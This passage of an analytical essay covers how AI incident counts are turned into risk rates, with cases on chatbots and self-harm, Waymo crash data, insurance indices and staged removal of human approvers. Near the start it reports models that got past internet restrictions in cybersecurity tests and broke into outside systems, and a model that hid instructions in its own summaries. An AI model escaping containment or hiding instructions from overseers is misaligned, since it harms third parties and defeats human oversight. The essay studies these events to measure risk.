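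The number of cases may also be too low. Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as critical, yet did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. If serious cases can go unnoticed for months at the company responsible, some have probably not come to light yet.

### How many similar tests passed quietly?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got past restrictions on their internet access during internal cybersecurity tests. The models broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many people have since asked whether such tests are safe to run.

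The break-in happened because the restrictions on internet access failed, not because anyone had withdrawn them. It therefore belongs in cell *c* of the table, with incidents that happened despite the safeguard. To estimate the baseline risk, we also need cell *d*, the tests with similar restrictions in which no model got out.

One break-in in 20 such tests would mean a risk of 5% per test, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 25%. One in 2,000 tests would mean a risk of 0.05%, with an interval from about 0.001% to 0.3%. A company might reasonably stop testing at the higher rate and only tighten the restrictions at the lower one, although even the lower rate may be unacceptable if a break-in harms outsiders.

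Counting the tests would be difficult because somebody has to decide which were similar enough to include. A test of a weaker model that could not have escaped should count for little. The agents also coordinated their actions, so a test with 100 agents may provide only about as much information as a single trial.

Tests with no reported incident also need checking. If investigators searched a random sample of them as thoroughly as they searched the test that went wrong, they might find smaller escapes.

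AI developers are unusually well placed to do this. Nobody keeps a list of every company that has dropped an approval step, but a developer can log every test it runs, with the restrictions that applied and what the models did. If OpenAI has such logs, it could publish the number of tests without revealing how the break-in worked.

### Finding hazards without a denominator

People who run AI incident databases can fairly say that they never set out to measure risk. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes that database's aim as making similar incidents less likely to happen again. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also lists preventing repeats among the uses of incident reports. One good report can be enough for that. A developer who reads that a model hid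 instructions in its own summaries can check another model's summaries the same day, however common or rare the problem is.

This defence seems right to me, and Billings gave the same one for NASA's aviation reports. But it is weaker for a database built from news stories. NASA hears from the pilot or controller who was there and has experts read the account. News reports about AI often lack technical details, so the people who add causes to the AI Incident Database have to mark each one as known or potential. OpenAI's reports should be more useful for finding hazards, because the company can examine what its models did.

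The defence also does not cover every use of these databases. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues cite this as an example of public demand for such statements and of the responsibility to get them right. McGregor lists the Guardian's story among the database's achievements.

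The headline may well be accurate, because a large collection of genuine cases sets a minimum for the total, which could be high enough to justify the phrase. But the collection can't show how likely a person is to become a victim or whether that risk is rising.

Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses. They also warn that a lack of records from a sector or country is not evidence that it has no incidents. This warning applies equally to a company that has removed its approval step and finds no similar cases in the database.

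## Estimating exposure for AI incident counts

To turn AI incident counts into rates, researchers need to know how much people used the systems involved. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a rise of 55%. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, and the same share of incidents reached the database in both years, incidents per unit of use fell by about 22%:

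(362 / 233) / 2 = 0.78

A modest change in reporting could reverse this. The table assumes that use doubled and that 10% of incidents reached the database in 2024.

| Reporting rate in 2025 | Change in incidents per unit of use |
| --- | --- |
| 15% | Down 48% |
| 10% | Down 22% |
| 7.8% | None |
| 7% | Up 11% |

The totals also keep changing after the year ends, so the most recent year is usually the least complete. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gave 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than the later figure. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, some because editors were working through older news.

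As a simple alternative, the OECD's monitor shows incidents as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen even as incidents have received more media attention. Dividing by news coverage adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for how much people use it. If newspapers printed twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, incidents' share of AI news would fall even if no system had become safer.

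A survey of businesses can include those that had no incidents. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that affected organisations had more incidents each, but the published figures don't show how much AI each one used.

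### Choosing a unit of use

Miles are an obvious unit of exposure for driverless cars, but most uses of AI have no equivalent. Nearly every large American employer screens job applicants with software, for example, yet nobody counts the decisions that AI influences. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, compares three possible units for medical AI:

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
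| --- | --- | --- |
| Model output | Every prediction, risk score or warning, even if no clinician sees it | Whether the output affected anyone's care |
| AI-assisted decision | Every documented case in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds | Outputs that no clinician responds to, and decisions that hospitals fail to log |
| Patient encounter | Every encounter in which an AI system is active | How much the system influenced the patient's care |

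The choice of denominator can change the incident rate by orders of magnitude. Suppose a hospital has 20 harmful incidents in a year, with 10,000 encounters, 40,000 assisted decisions and 2 million outputs. Its rate is 0.2% per encounter, 0.05% per decision or 0.001% per output. If it then installs a program that produces another 2 million scores a year that nobody reads, the rate per output halves, although patients are no safer.

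Santoro thinks hospitals could count assisted decisions if their record systems flagged them, which most don't. That unit seems the most useful of the three for judging advice to clinicians, but it can distort the incident rate when a hospital withdraws a safeguard. If the hospital lets the software order tests without a clinician's response, those orders drop out of the count. Any harm they cause might still appear among the incidents, so the rate could rise even if the risk per order stayed the same.

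Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate can't show whether the AI caused the harm unless it is compared with the rate in care without the AI. He also wants separate rates by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average can hide a high rate in one group.

When nobody counts how often a technology is used, researchers may try a proxy. Abraham and colleagues estimate exposure to deepfakes from GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that programmers give to software projects. They add up the stars of eight open-source tools and halve each star's weight every 24 months. The total tracks interest in the tools, but not how many deepfakes people make with them. They accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per deepfake.

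They also adjust for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake". After both adjustments, the increase in deepfake incidents begins in March 2022, whereas the raw counts did not surge until 2023. But adjusting for attention may remove some of the real increase, because a wave of fraud can make people search for the word.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues, who describe six filters through which harms drop out of incident databases, also propose a method for comparing two periods. It starts with a precise question with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For instance, among payments (subject) that software makes without a person's approval (opportunity), how many go to a fraudster (risk event) per year (timeframe)?

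The analyst then makes separate estimates of harm (the number of risk events) and exposure for each period. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers:

1. **Direct measurement.** An authoritative source, such as a register of car crashes, gives the number.
2. **Combined proxies.** The analyst builds an estimate from several partial sources.
3. **Expert judgement.** No public source supports even a rough figure, so experts give a plausible range.
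4. **Abstention.** The experts can't agree, or their range covers more than a factor of 100, and the analyst gives no estimate.

The weakest estimate determines the confidence in the result. Incident databases usually supply only a lower bound on harm.

Assessors using this method can call a trend unclassifiable, as Mengesha and colleagues did for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Data showed that breaches at these firms had fallen from 117 to 50 in a year, but breaches across the whole financial sector had risen from 927 to 1,300, and the researchers thought the drop at large firms was probably noise. Nobody had counted attempted attacks either. Calculating a rate requires counting failed attacks as well as successful ones, but neither attackers nor victims have much reason to report failures.

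If the analyst does have estimates, they then give each one an *uncertainty factor*. An estimate of 4 million with a factor of 2 has a 95% range from 2 million to 8 million. The analyst chooses the factor by judgement, since the method has no formula for it. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and calculates how exposure and harm per exposure changed in each draw. Changes of less than about 5% count as flat.

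The two directions of change give four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Total harm can grow under a "mitigating" trajectory if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls. The label therefore describes only the safety of each use, not whether total harm is acceptable.

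### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main case study compares conversations from 2024 and 2025 in which American users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They define the risk event as a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, whether or not anyone is hurt.

No source counts these conversations, so they estimate exposure from proxies:

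1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025.
2. About 18% of them were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to 60%. Dividing by that share gives the American users of all chatbots, about 34 million a week at the start and 243 million at the end.
4. OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
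5. Adding up the months gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate harm, they multiply each month's conversations by the share of responses that OpenAI would classify as "undesired". They use OpenAI's published tests to estimate this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones.

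| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

Harm rose by two-thirds, but exposure tripled, so the trajectory is "mitigating". With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method's weights are 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

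With the same inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the random draws, rises in 14% and is flat in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% to penalise disagreement about the direction, which leaves roughly 69% to divide between "mitigating" and "escalating". These weights are therefore not ordinary probabilities, and reading 58.6% as the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation would understate the model's estimate of about 82%.

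The model also treats the harm and exposure estimates as independent, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the undesired share. If the true number of users were twice as high in both years, both estimates would double and the share would stay the same. The result therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's tests and on how well they represent real conversations, including those on other companies' chatbots.

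The second assumption matters less than it might seem. If other chatbots had 40% of the conversations in 2025 and still gave undesired responses 60% of the time, the average share of undesired responses would have fallen to about 44%. For the average to stay at 60%, the other chatbots would have had to give an undesired response every time.

The first assumption is more doubtful. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, which probably produce more undesired responses than typical ones. It also published some results only as graphs or relative changes. Older models got worse over long conversations. The figure of 4 million harmful conversations could easily be several times too high or too low.

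### The lower bound of 10,014 to 110,025

The same case study shows how little an incident database can add to such an estimate. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, which gave a total of 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations, and two for 2024, with one harm each.

Nine of the 12 entries were about individual people or safety tests. The large numbers come from two entries about general patterns: OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed intended to promote harm. The range is wide because the language model that assessed the entries had to guess how many harmful conversations each represented.

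Treated as a trend, these numbers would imply that harm increased by a factor of 5,000 to 55,000 in a year, while the proxy estimate is a factor of 1.7. Mengesha and colleagues note that both show an increase, but this agreement is weak support because OpenAI's figures on suicidal users apparently contributed to both. The number of users who have suicidal thoughts also doesn't establish how many received a harmful response, so 10,014 may not be a minimum.

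The bound barely affects the classification because it is far below the estimate of 4 million. It would matter if the database captured a large share of the harm, but the two cases recorded for 2024 are less than one millionth of the estimated total.

### Why trends are more reliable than levels

If an estimate of harm or exposure is off by the same factor in two periods, the error cancels when the analyst compares them as a ratio, just as an equal reporting rate cancels out of a risk ratio. If OpenAI's tests made chatbots look ten times as harmful as they are in real conversations, the true harm totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. Harm would still have risen by a factor of 1.7 and harm per conversation fallen by 44%, but the share of conversations that went wrong in 2024 would be 6% instead of 60%.

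An error that changes between the periods doesn't cancel out. The classification would be wrong if reporting fell as AI became less newsworthy, or if the estimate for the later year depended more on guesswork. The estimate of exposure to chatbots has the second problem. ChatGPT's share of users fell, so the 2025 figure relies more on the assumption that other companies behave like OpenAI.

Driverless cars provide a case with better data. Mengesha and colleagues use reports that American companies must file, in which the number of crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly a guess, because they divided the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, by the average of two estimates of its market share, 49% and 68%. Using either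 estimate alone would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

A trend is often not enough to decide whether to withdraw a safeguard. A company that saves $1 by skipping a check needs to know whether the extra risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, and a 44% fall is compatible with both.

### Incidents and usage in the insurance industry

Insurers also want to know whether AI is becoming safer per use, because they have to set premiums. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents an index by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and compares it to road deaths per mile. The index covers *frontier AI*, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

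The incident side averages four series: cases in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures of content it had to act on or report, similar disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage side averages the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending has double weight to balance the consumer figures. Each series starts at 1 in 2023 where data exist.

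By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so it relied on company disclosures that were mostly missing for 2023.

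This check shows that no single source produces the decline, but it can't detect an error that several sources share. Trout and colleagues list many possible errors, which push in different directions:

| Problem | Effect on the apparent decline |
| --- | --- |
| News outlets cover fewer AI failures as they become routine | Exaggerates it |
| Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports | Understates it |
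| AI companies get better at detecting misuse | Understates it |
| Newer models process far more text for the same task | Exaggerates it |
| Google's usage includes AI in ordinary searches | Exaggerates it |
| Prices fall, so the same spending buys more use | Understates it |

For the AI Incident Database, they suspect that growing underreporting greatly outweighs the effect of public interest. If the reporting rate across the index had fallen from 10% to about 2%, that would explain the whole decline without any change in the true rate of incidents. A drop that large seems unlikely for lawsuits but is harder to rule out for news stories.

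A comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1 times while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8 times, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may hide a larger improvement, but it is also possible that OpenAI kept detecting the same share of problems and the underlying rate barely changed.

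Trout and colleagues draw a cautious conclusion because they have only three yearly data points and the incident index mixes real harms with harms that companies prevented. They also point out that the ratio doesn't measure how severe each incident is. Their examples of serious failures range from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If the incident rate fell by 80% but the average loss per incident rose fivefold, the expected loss would not fall.

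The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share authors as well as data. McGregor, for example, co-authored this work, the phase study by Abraham and colleagues, and the trajectory method paper.

### Exposure with and without a safeguard

All of these estimates measure exposure to AI systems as a whole. To judge the removal of a safeguard, analysts have to divide that exposure between systems that have the safeguard and systems that don't, because the average incident rate can fall even when the removal is harmful.

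Suppose software completes a million tasks in 2024, all with a human approver. The next year the software improves and its use triples, while some companies drop the approver:

| | Tasks | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, all with an approver | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2025, with an approver | 2,500,000 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 2025, without an approver | 500,000 | 80 | 1.6 |
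| 2025, total | 3,000,000 | 180 | 0.6 |

Exposure rose and harm per task fell by 40%, so the trajectory is "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues read that label as a sign that existing safeguards are working. But tasks without an approver were four times as risky as tasks with one. If the two groups were otherwise similar, removing approvers caused about 60 of the 80 incidents in tasks without one. A manager who saw only the totals might take them as a reason to remove more approvers.

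An analyst could handle this distinction by asking the four-part question once about payments made with a person's approval and once about payments made without it. The data for this is hard to find, because public sources on AI use count users, messages and spending, but not approval steps. Srivastava and Sah suggest working with companies to get their audit data, and collecting logs of failures that someone caught before they took effect.

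Even then, the tasks that lost the approver might have been riskier to begin with. Srivastava and Sah recommend a measure called the *E-value*, which gives the strength that a hidden difference would need to explain a result away. For a risk ratio *RR* it is

E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

With a ratio of 4, the E-value is about 7.5. An unmeasured feature, such as task difficulty, would have to be associated with both removal and incidents by a factor of at least 7.5 each to explain the whole difference. Weaker associations could still explain part of it.

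Public records of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are unlikely to supply the missing exposure data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public disclosures of agent failures and warns that "controls that hold are seldom reported". It adds that its counts are not estimates of how common incidents are or how well controls work.

The chatbot study comes closest to a comparison with and without a safeguard, because OpenAI tested older and newer models on the same kind of conversation. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall in undesired responses to better safeguards. If OpenAI withdrew those improvements and the share of undesired responses rose from 8% back to 60%, 12 million conversations a year would produce about 6.2 million more undesired responses. The doubts about the test conversations also apply to this estimate, and the newer models probably differ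 in other ways too. But the comparison needed no incident reports, only a test of both versions that counted good and bad responses.

Insurers might eventually make such comparisons outside the laboratory. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask customers about their safeguards, track how much AI each customer uses, and set premiums accordingly. An insurer that did this would have exposure figures for companies with and without an approver, including those that never made a claim. It would also need to know when a customer stopped using the approver mid-policy, which a questionnaire at the yearly renewal could miss.

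## Removing human supervision from driverless cars and AI agents

Driverless cars come closer than most AI systems to having the exposure data that insurers would need, because at least one company publishes its mileage. The safeguard in these cars is a *safety driver*, a person behind the wheel who takes over if the software makes a mistake. Companies usually test with a safety driver first and remove the driver later. People who use AI agents make a similar choice when they stop approving each action.

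### What operators have to report

Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). US federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, makes 106 named companies report crashes in which an automated system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current deadlines:

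| Type of crash | Driverless systems | Driver assistance that a person must supervise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Five days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000, or less if the driverless car hit something or crashed alone | Middle of the next month | No report |

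In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location as well. IIHS (2026) also complained that the crash data contain duplicate records and that some companies redact their whole description of a crash. NHTSA declined to require mileage, saying that the reports are an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to collect data on near misses and successful interventions by the software, because that would burden companies.

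NHTSA also no longer requires companies to file a report for months in which they had no crashes. A missing report can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report one.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles but other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how often the other companies' cars crash. Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist, partly because of mandatory reporting, but this overstates what the federal rules achieve.

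California requires more reporting. Under the *Order to Adopt*, the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised in April 2026, a company with a permit for regular driverless service must report every quarter how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode. It must also send the state its federal crash reports, and tell the state if it had no collisions. The text of the mileage rule doesn't require the company to say whether a safety driver was in the car.

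The state also makes companies withdraw the safety driver in stages. They must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to run a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is far too little driving to measure the effect of removing the driver. By the rule of three, if a company drives 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on its crash rate is still 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's own comparison. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, so the decision doesn't rest on the miles alone.

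### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, its cars had about 183 injury crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,024.

Waymo built the human figure in four steps:

1. Take police crash records and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
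2. Count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by everyone's miles would make human drivers look much safer than they are.
3. Add the injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total.
4. Give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because denser areas tend to have more crashes.

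The third step is necessary because the two groups' reporting rates differ and so don't cancel. Waymo must report every injury crash, while people often don't call the police. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges the share may be different in its cities. Even without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't use this correction and gives about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

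Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, used the same approach for the first 56.7 million miles and also found significantly fewer injury crashes.

IIHS did its own analysis of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of redundant records, then dropped about a quarter of the remaining incidents, such as those that weren't on public roads. They read the descriptions of the other 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

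The 68% depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people report. If they had put twice as many Waymo crashes in that category, the reduction would have been 36%. Results for single cities also differ a lot. IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting by area may account for some of the gap.

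IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. IIHS also had to use Waymo's mileage data, so its study is not fully independent of the company.

### The same car with a safety driver

These studies help show whether a robotaxi is safer than a car with a human driver. They don't measure the effect of removing the safety driver, which would require a comparison with the same car, running the same software, with a safety driver on board.

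If Waymos with a human supervisor would have had 0.4 injury crashes per million miles, removing the supervisor raised the rate by about two-thirds, to 0.67. If they would have had 1.0, perhaps because bored supervisors take over at the wrong moment, removing the supervisor cut the rate by a third. In both cases, Waymo's driverless cars would have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

The IIHS study contains part of the right comparison. Besides the 64 driverless crashes, it found 25 in which a person was supervising a Waymo. The study gives the driverless miles, which imply 1.28 crashes per million, but not the supervised miles. The answer depends on that missing number:

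| Supervised miles | Supervised crashes per million miles | Driverless rate relative to supervised rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 19.5 million | 1.28 | 1 |
| 40 million | 0.63 | 2 |

Waymo presumably knows how far it drove with supervision, and California's records of test miles could supply part of that mileage. Even with the full mileage, chance could shift the ratio by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, because there were only 25 supervised crashes.

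The comparison would probably also make removing safety drivers look safer than it is, because companies tend to use them in new cities and with new software, and to remove them where the car already drives well.

Another problem is deciding which crashes to count. IIHS excluded those in which the automation wasn't engaged, which makes sense for judging the software. Judging the safety driver should include crashes that happen just after the driver takes over, since having a safety driver makes clumsy takeovers possible. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analyses federal reports of such crashes for NHTSA, but offers descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

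A company could measure whether safety drivers prevent crashes, without selection bias, by assigning them at random to cars with the same software in the same areas. If a safety driver would halve the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each group would need to drive about 70 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's fleet covers millions of miles a week, so the driverless group would finish quickly, but paying safety drivers for the other group's miles would be very expensive.

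Another method is to record each time a safety driver takes over and simulate what the car would have done if the driver hadn't. This requires far fewer miles of driving, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

Waymo has removed the safety driver but kept some human help, since its cars can request information from a person elsewhere in confusing situations. Even a perfect comparison therefore wouldn't show what happens with no human supervision.

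### Freeways and rare situations

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Shortly before, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had said that on freeways "the edge cases are different", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Construction work is one example, and problems in construction zones led Waymo to pause its freeway service in May 2026. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

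On November 5, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic (The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the dates). On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard".

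None of this affects the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and it wouldn't count these events anyway because nobody crashed. NHTSA's crash reports would normally leave them out for the same reason.

Even if the comparison included freeways, a very dangerous situation could barely change the average. Suppose one mile in 100,000 passes through an unusual road closure, and the risk of an injury crash there is 1,000 times the average. Over 271 million miles, those closures would add fewer than two injury crashes to the 183, raising the overall rate by about 1%.

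Exposure to this hazard is better measured by the number of closures cars encounter than by miles driven. The three cars on Route 101 probably made the same mistake at the same closure, so they are closer to one failure than to three.

Crash rates also exclude harm to people who were not in a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers that driverless cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, that death would not appear in any comparison of crashes per mile.

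The DMV could act without knowing how often cars entered closures, because the November incidents showed that the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May hadn't fully worked. The rate would be more useful for deciding when to lift the ban. If cars used to enter one closure in 500, they would have to encounter about 1,500 independent closures without entering any to show, by the rule of three, that the risk is now lower.

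Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Restoring this safeguard lets the company count how often the specialists have to intervene at a closure and how many closures the cars handle without help.

### Counting what agents do without approval

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a computer. Its user can approve each command or let the agent run them without asking. A developer's logs could provide the exposure data by recording each action and whether somebody approved it. Harm is harder to count, because it may be weeks before anyone notices that a file was deleted.

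Even if AI agents caused harm at the same rate with and without human approval, approval could still be very effective, because people may drop it only for easy tasks in folders where the agent can't do much damage.

### Separating failures from harm

Srivastava and Sah's framework, which gave an implausible result for Knight Capital, is more useful as a guide to what to measure. It splits the risk of each decision into two parts:

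Probability of harm = P(F) × P(H | F, A)

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by proposing a bad action. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm when the system has automation level *A*, which ranges from 0 to 1. Better software lowers P(F), and a human approver lowers P(H | F, A).

In the worked example, a lender's software handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000.

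| | With human review (*A* = 0.1) | With little human review (*A* = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures per month | 30 | 30 |
| Share of failures that cause harm | 15% | 85% |
| Harmful failures per month | 4.5 | 25.5 |
| Expected loss per month | $225,000 | $1,275,000 |

Dropping the review adds 21 harmful failures a month, an excess risk of 2.1 percentage points. The extra failures cost $1,050,000 and the review costs $100,000, so the lender should keep the review.

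In this invented example, the review costs $100 per application and prevents harm in 70% of failures, so it pays for itself only if the software's failure rate is above about 0.29%. If the failure rate fell from 3% to 0.2%, dropping the review would save money, even though reviewers would still catch the same share of failures.

The calculation assumes that automation doesn't change the failure rate. A lender that drops the review might test its software more carefully. If that cut failures from 3% to 1%, the excess risk would be only 0.4 points. The failure rate could also rise if the lender used the time it saved to process more unusual applications.

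Srivastava and Sah also show that P(H | F, A) equals the share of failures that the system carries out, which a company can measure from its logs. This holds only if every failure the system carries out does harm. A coding agent's failures often don't, because the user can restore a file from a backup.

Their automation score can also understate the effect of removing a human approver, because it is the highest of three scores, which measure who makes the decision, how hard the system is to override, and how slowly people detect a failure. If a company that scores 0.9 for slow detection removes its approver, its decision score rises from 0.5 to 1, but its overall score rises only from 0.9 to 1. Anyone studying approval should therefore also record whether an approver was present.

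The Bayesian part of the framework is a proposal to update P(H | F, A) as incidents accumulate. It relies on Bayes' rule:

P(H | F, A) = P(F, A | H) × P(H) / P(F, A)

Incident records can help estimate the first term on the right, the share of harmful cases that occurred at a given automation level. But the denominator includes failures that did no harm, which incident records leave out. Srivastava and Sah treat the denominator as a constant in this formula, although they say elsewhere that testing the framework requires denominators.

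They also suggest studying rules that require human review above a fixed threshold. If a company reviews every payment over $10,000, payments of $9,900 and $10,100 should be very similar apart from the review, so comparing how often each goes wrong would measure the effect of review near $10,000. The comparison would fail if staff split large payments to avoid review, and it would provide little evidence about payments of $1 million.

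### What a withdrawal log would contain

Unlike an incident database, a withdrawal log would start with the removal, and somebody would have to make the entry before knowing how it turned out. Each entry would need the following:

| Information | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Dates of the removal and any restoration | Divides the exposure into periods with and without the safeguard |
| Scope, meaning the actions, users and systems affected | A safe record for editing text does not cover payments |
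| Reason for the removal, and recent incidents | Shows whether people chose a low-risk place or followed a quiet spell |
| Model version and remaining safeguards | Identifies the system that the result applies to |
| Number of actions with and without the safeguard, by type | Supplies the denominators |
| Outcome on fixed dates, including "no incident found" | Captures the unrecorded successes |
| How people searched for harm | Shows whether a clean record means anything |

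California already collects some of this data for driverless cars. Companies report their miles and say when they had no collisions. They must also get permission before they add a new type of road, a new area or a much higher top speed, so the state has a dated record of each change.

A log alone doesn't solve the problem of non-random withdrawal. For that, a company should remove the safeguard in stages and keep it in a comparison group. With an approval step, it could work like this:

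1. Keep approval everywhere for a month, and record what approvers block and whether it would have done harm.
2. Decide on the largest acceptable excess risk, and on what would make the company restore approval.
3. Remove approval from a randomly chosen tenth of teams. Choosing whole teams is better than choosing single actions, because people may write requests differently once nobody checks them.
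4. Search for harm equally hard in both groups. Reviewers can check a random sample of actions without knowing which group each one came from.
5. Remove approval from more teams only if the upper limit on the excess risk is acceptable, and always keep it in some randomly chosen teams.

Suppose teams with approval and teams without it each complete 100,000 actions, with 10 harmful actions in the first group and 25 in the second. The excess risk is 1.5 per 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.7. If the company had set a limit of 2 per 10,000, it shouldn't remove approval from more teams yet, because the interval extends above that limit.

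That interval assumes that harmful actions are independent. If a few careless teams cause most of them, the interval will be wider. If the variance doubled, the interval would run from just below zero to 3.1, so the company couldn't be confident that removal did any harm. Adding teams would narrow the interval more than recording more actions from the same teams.

### Model updates and severe harms

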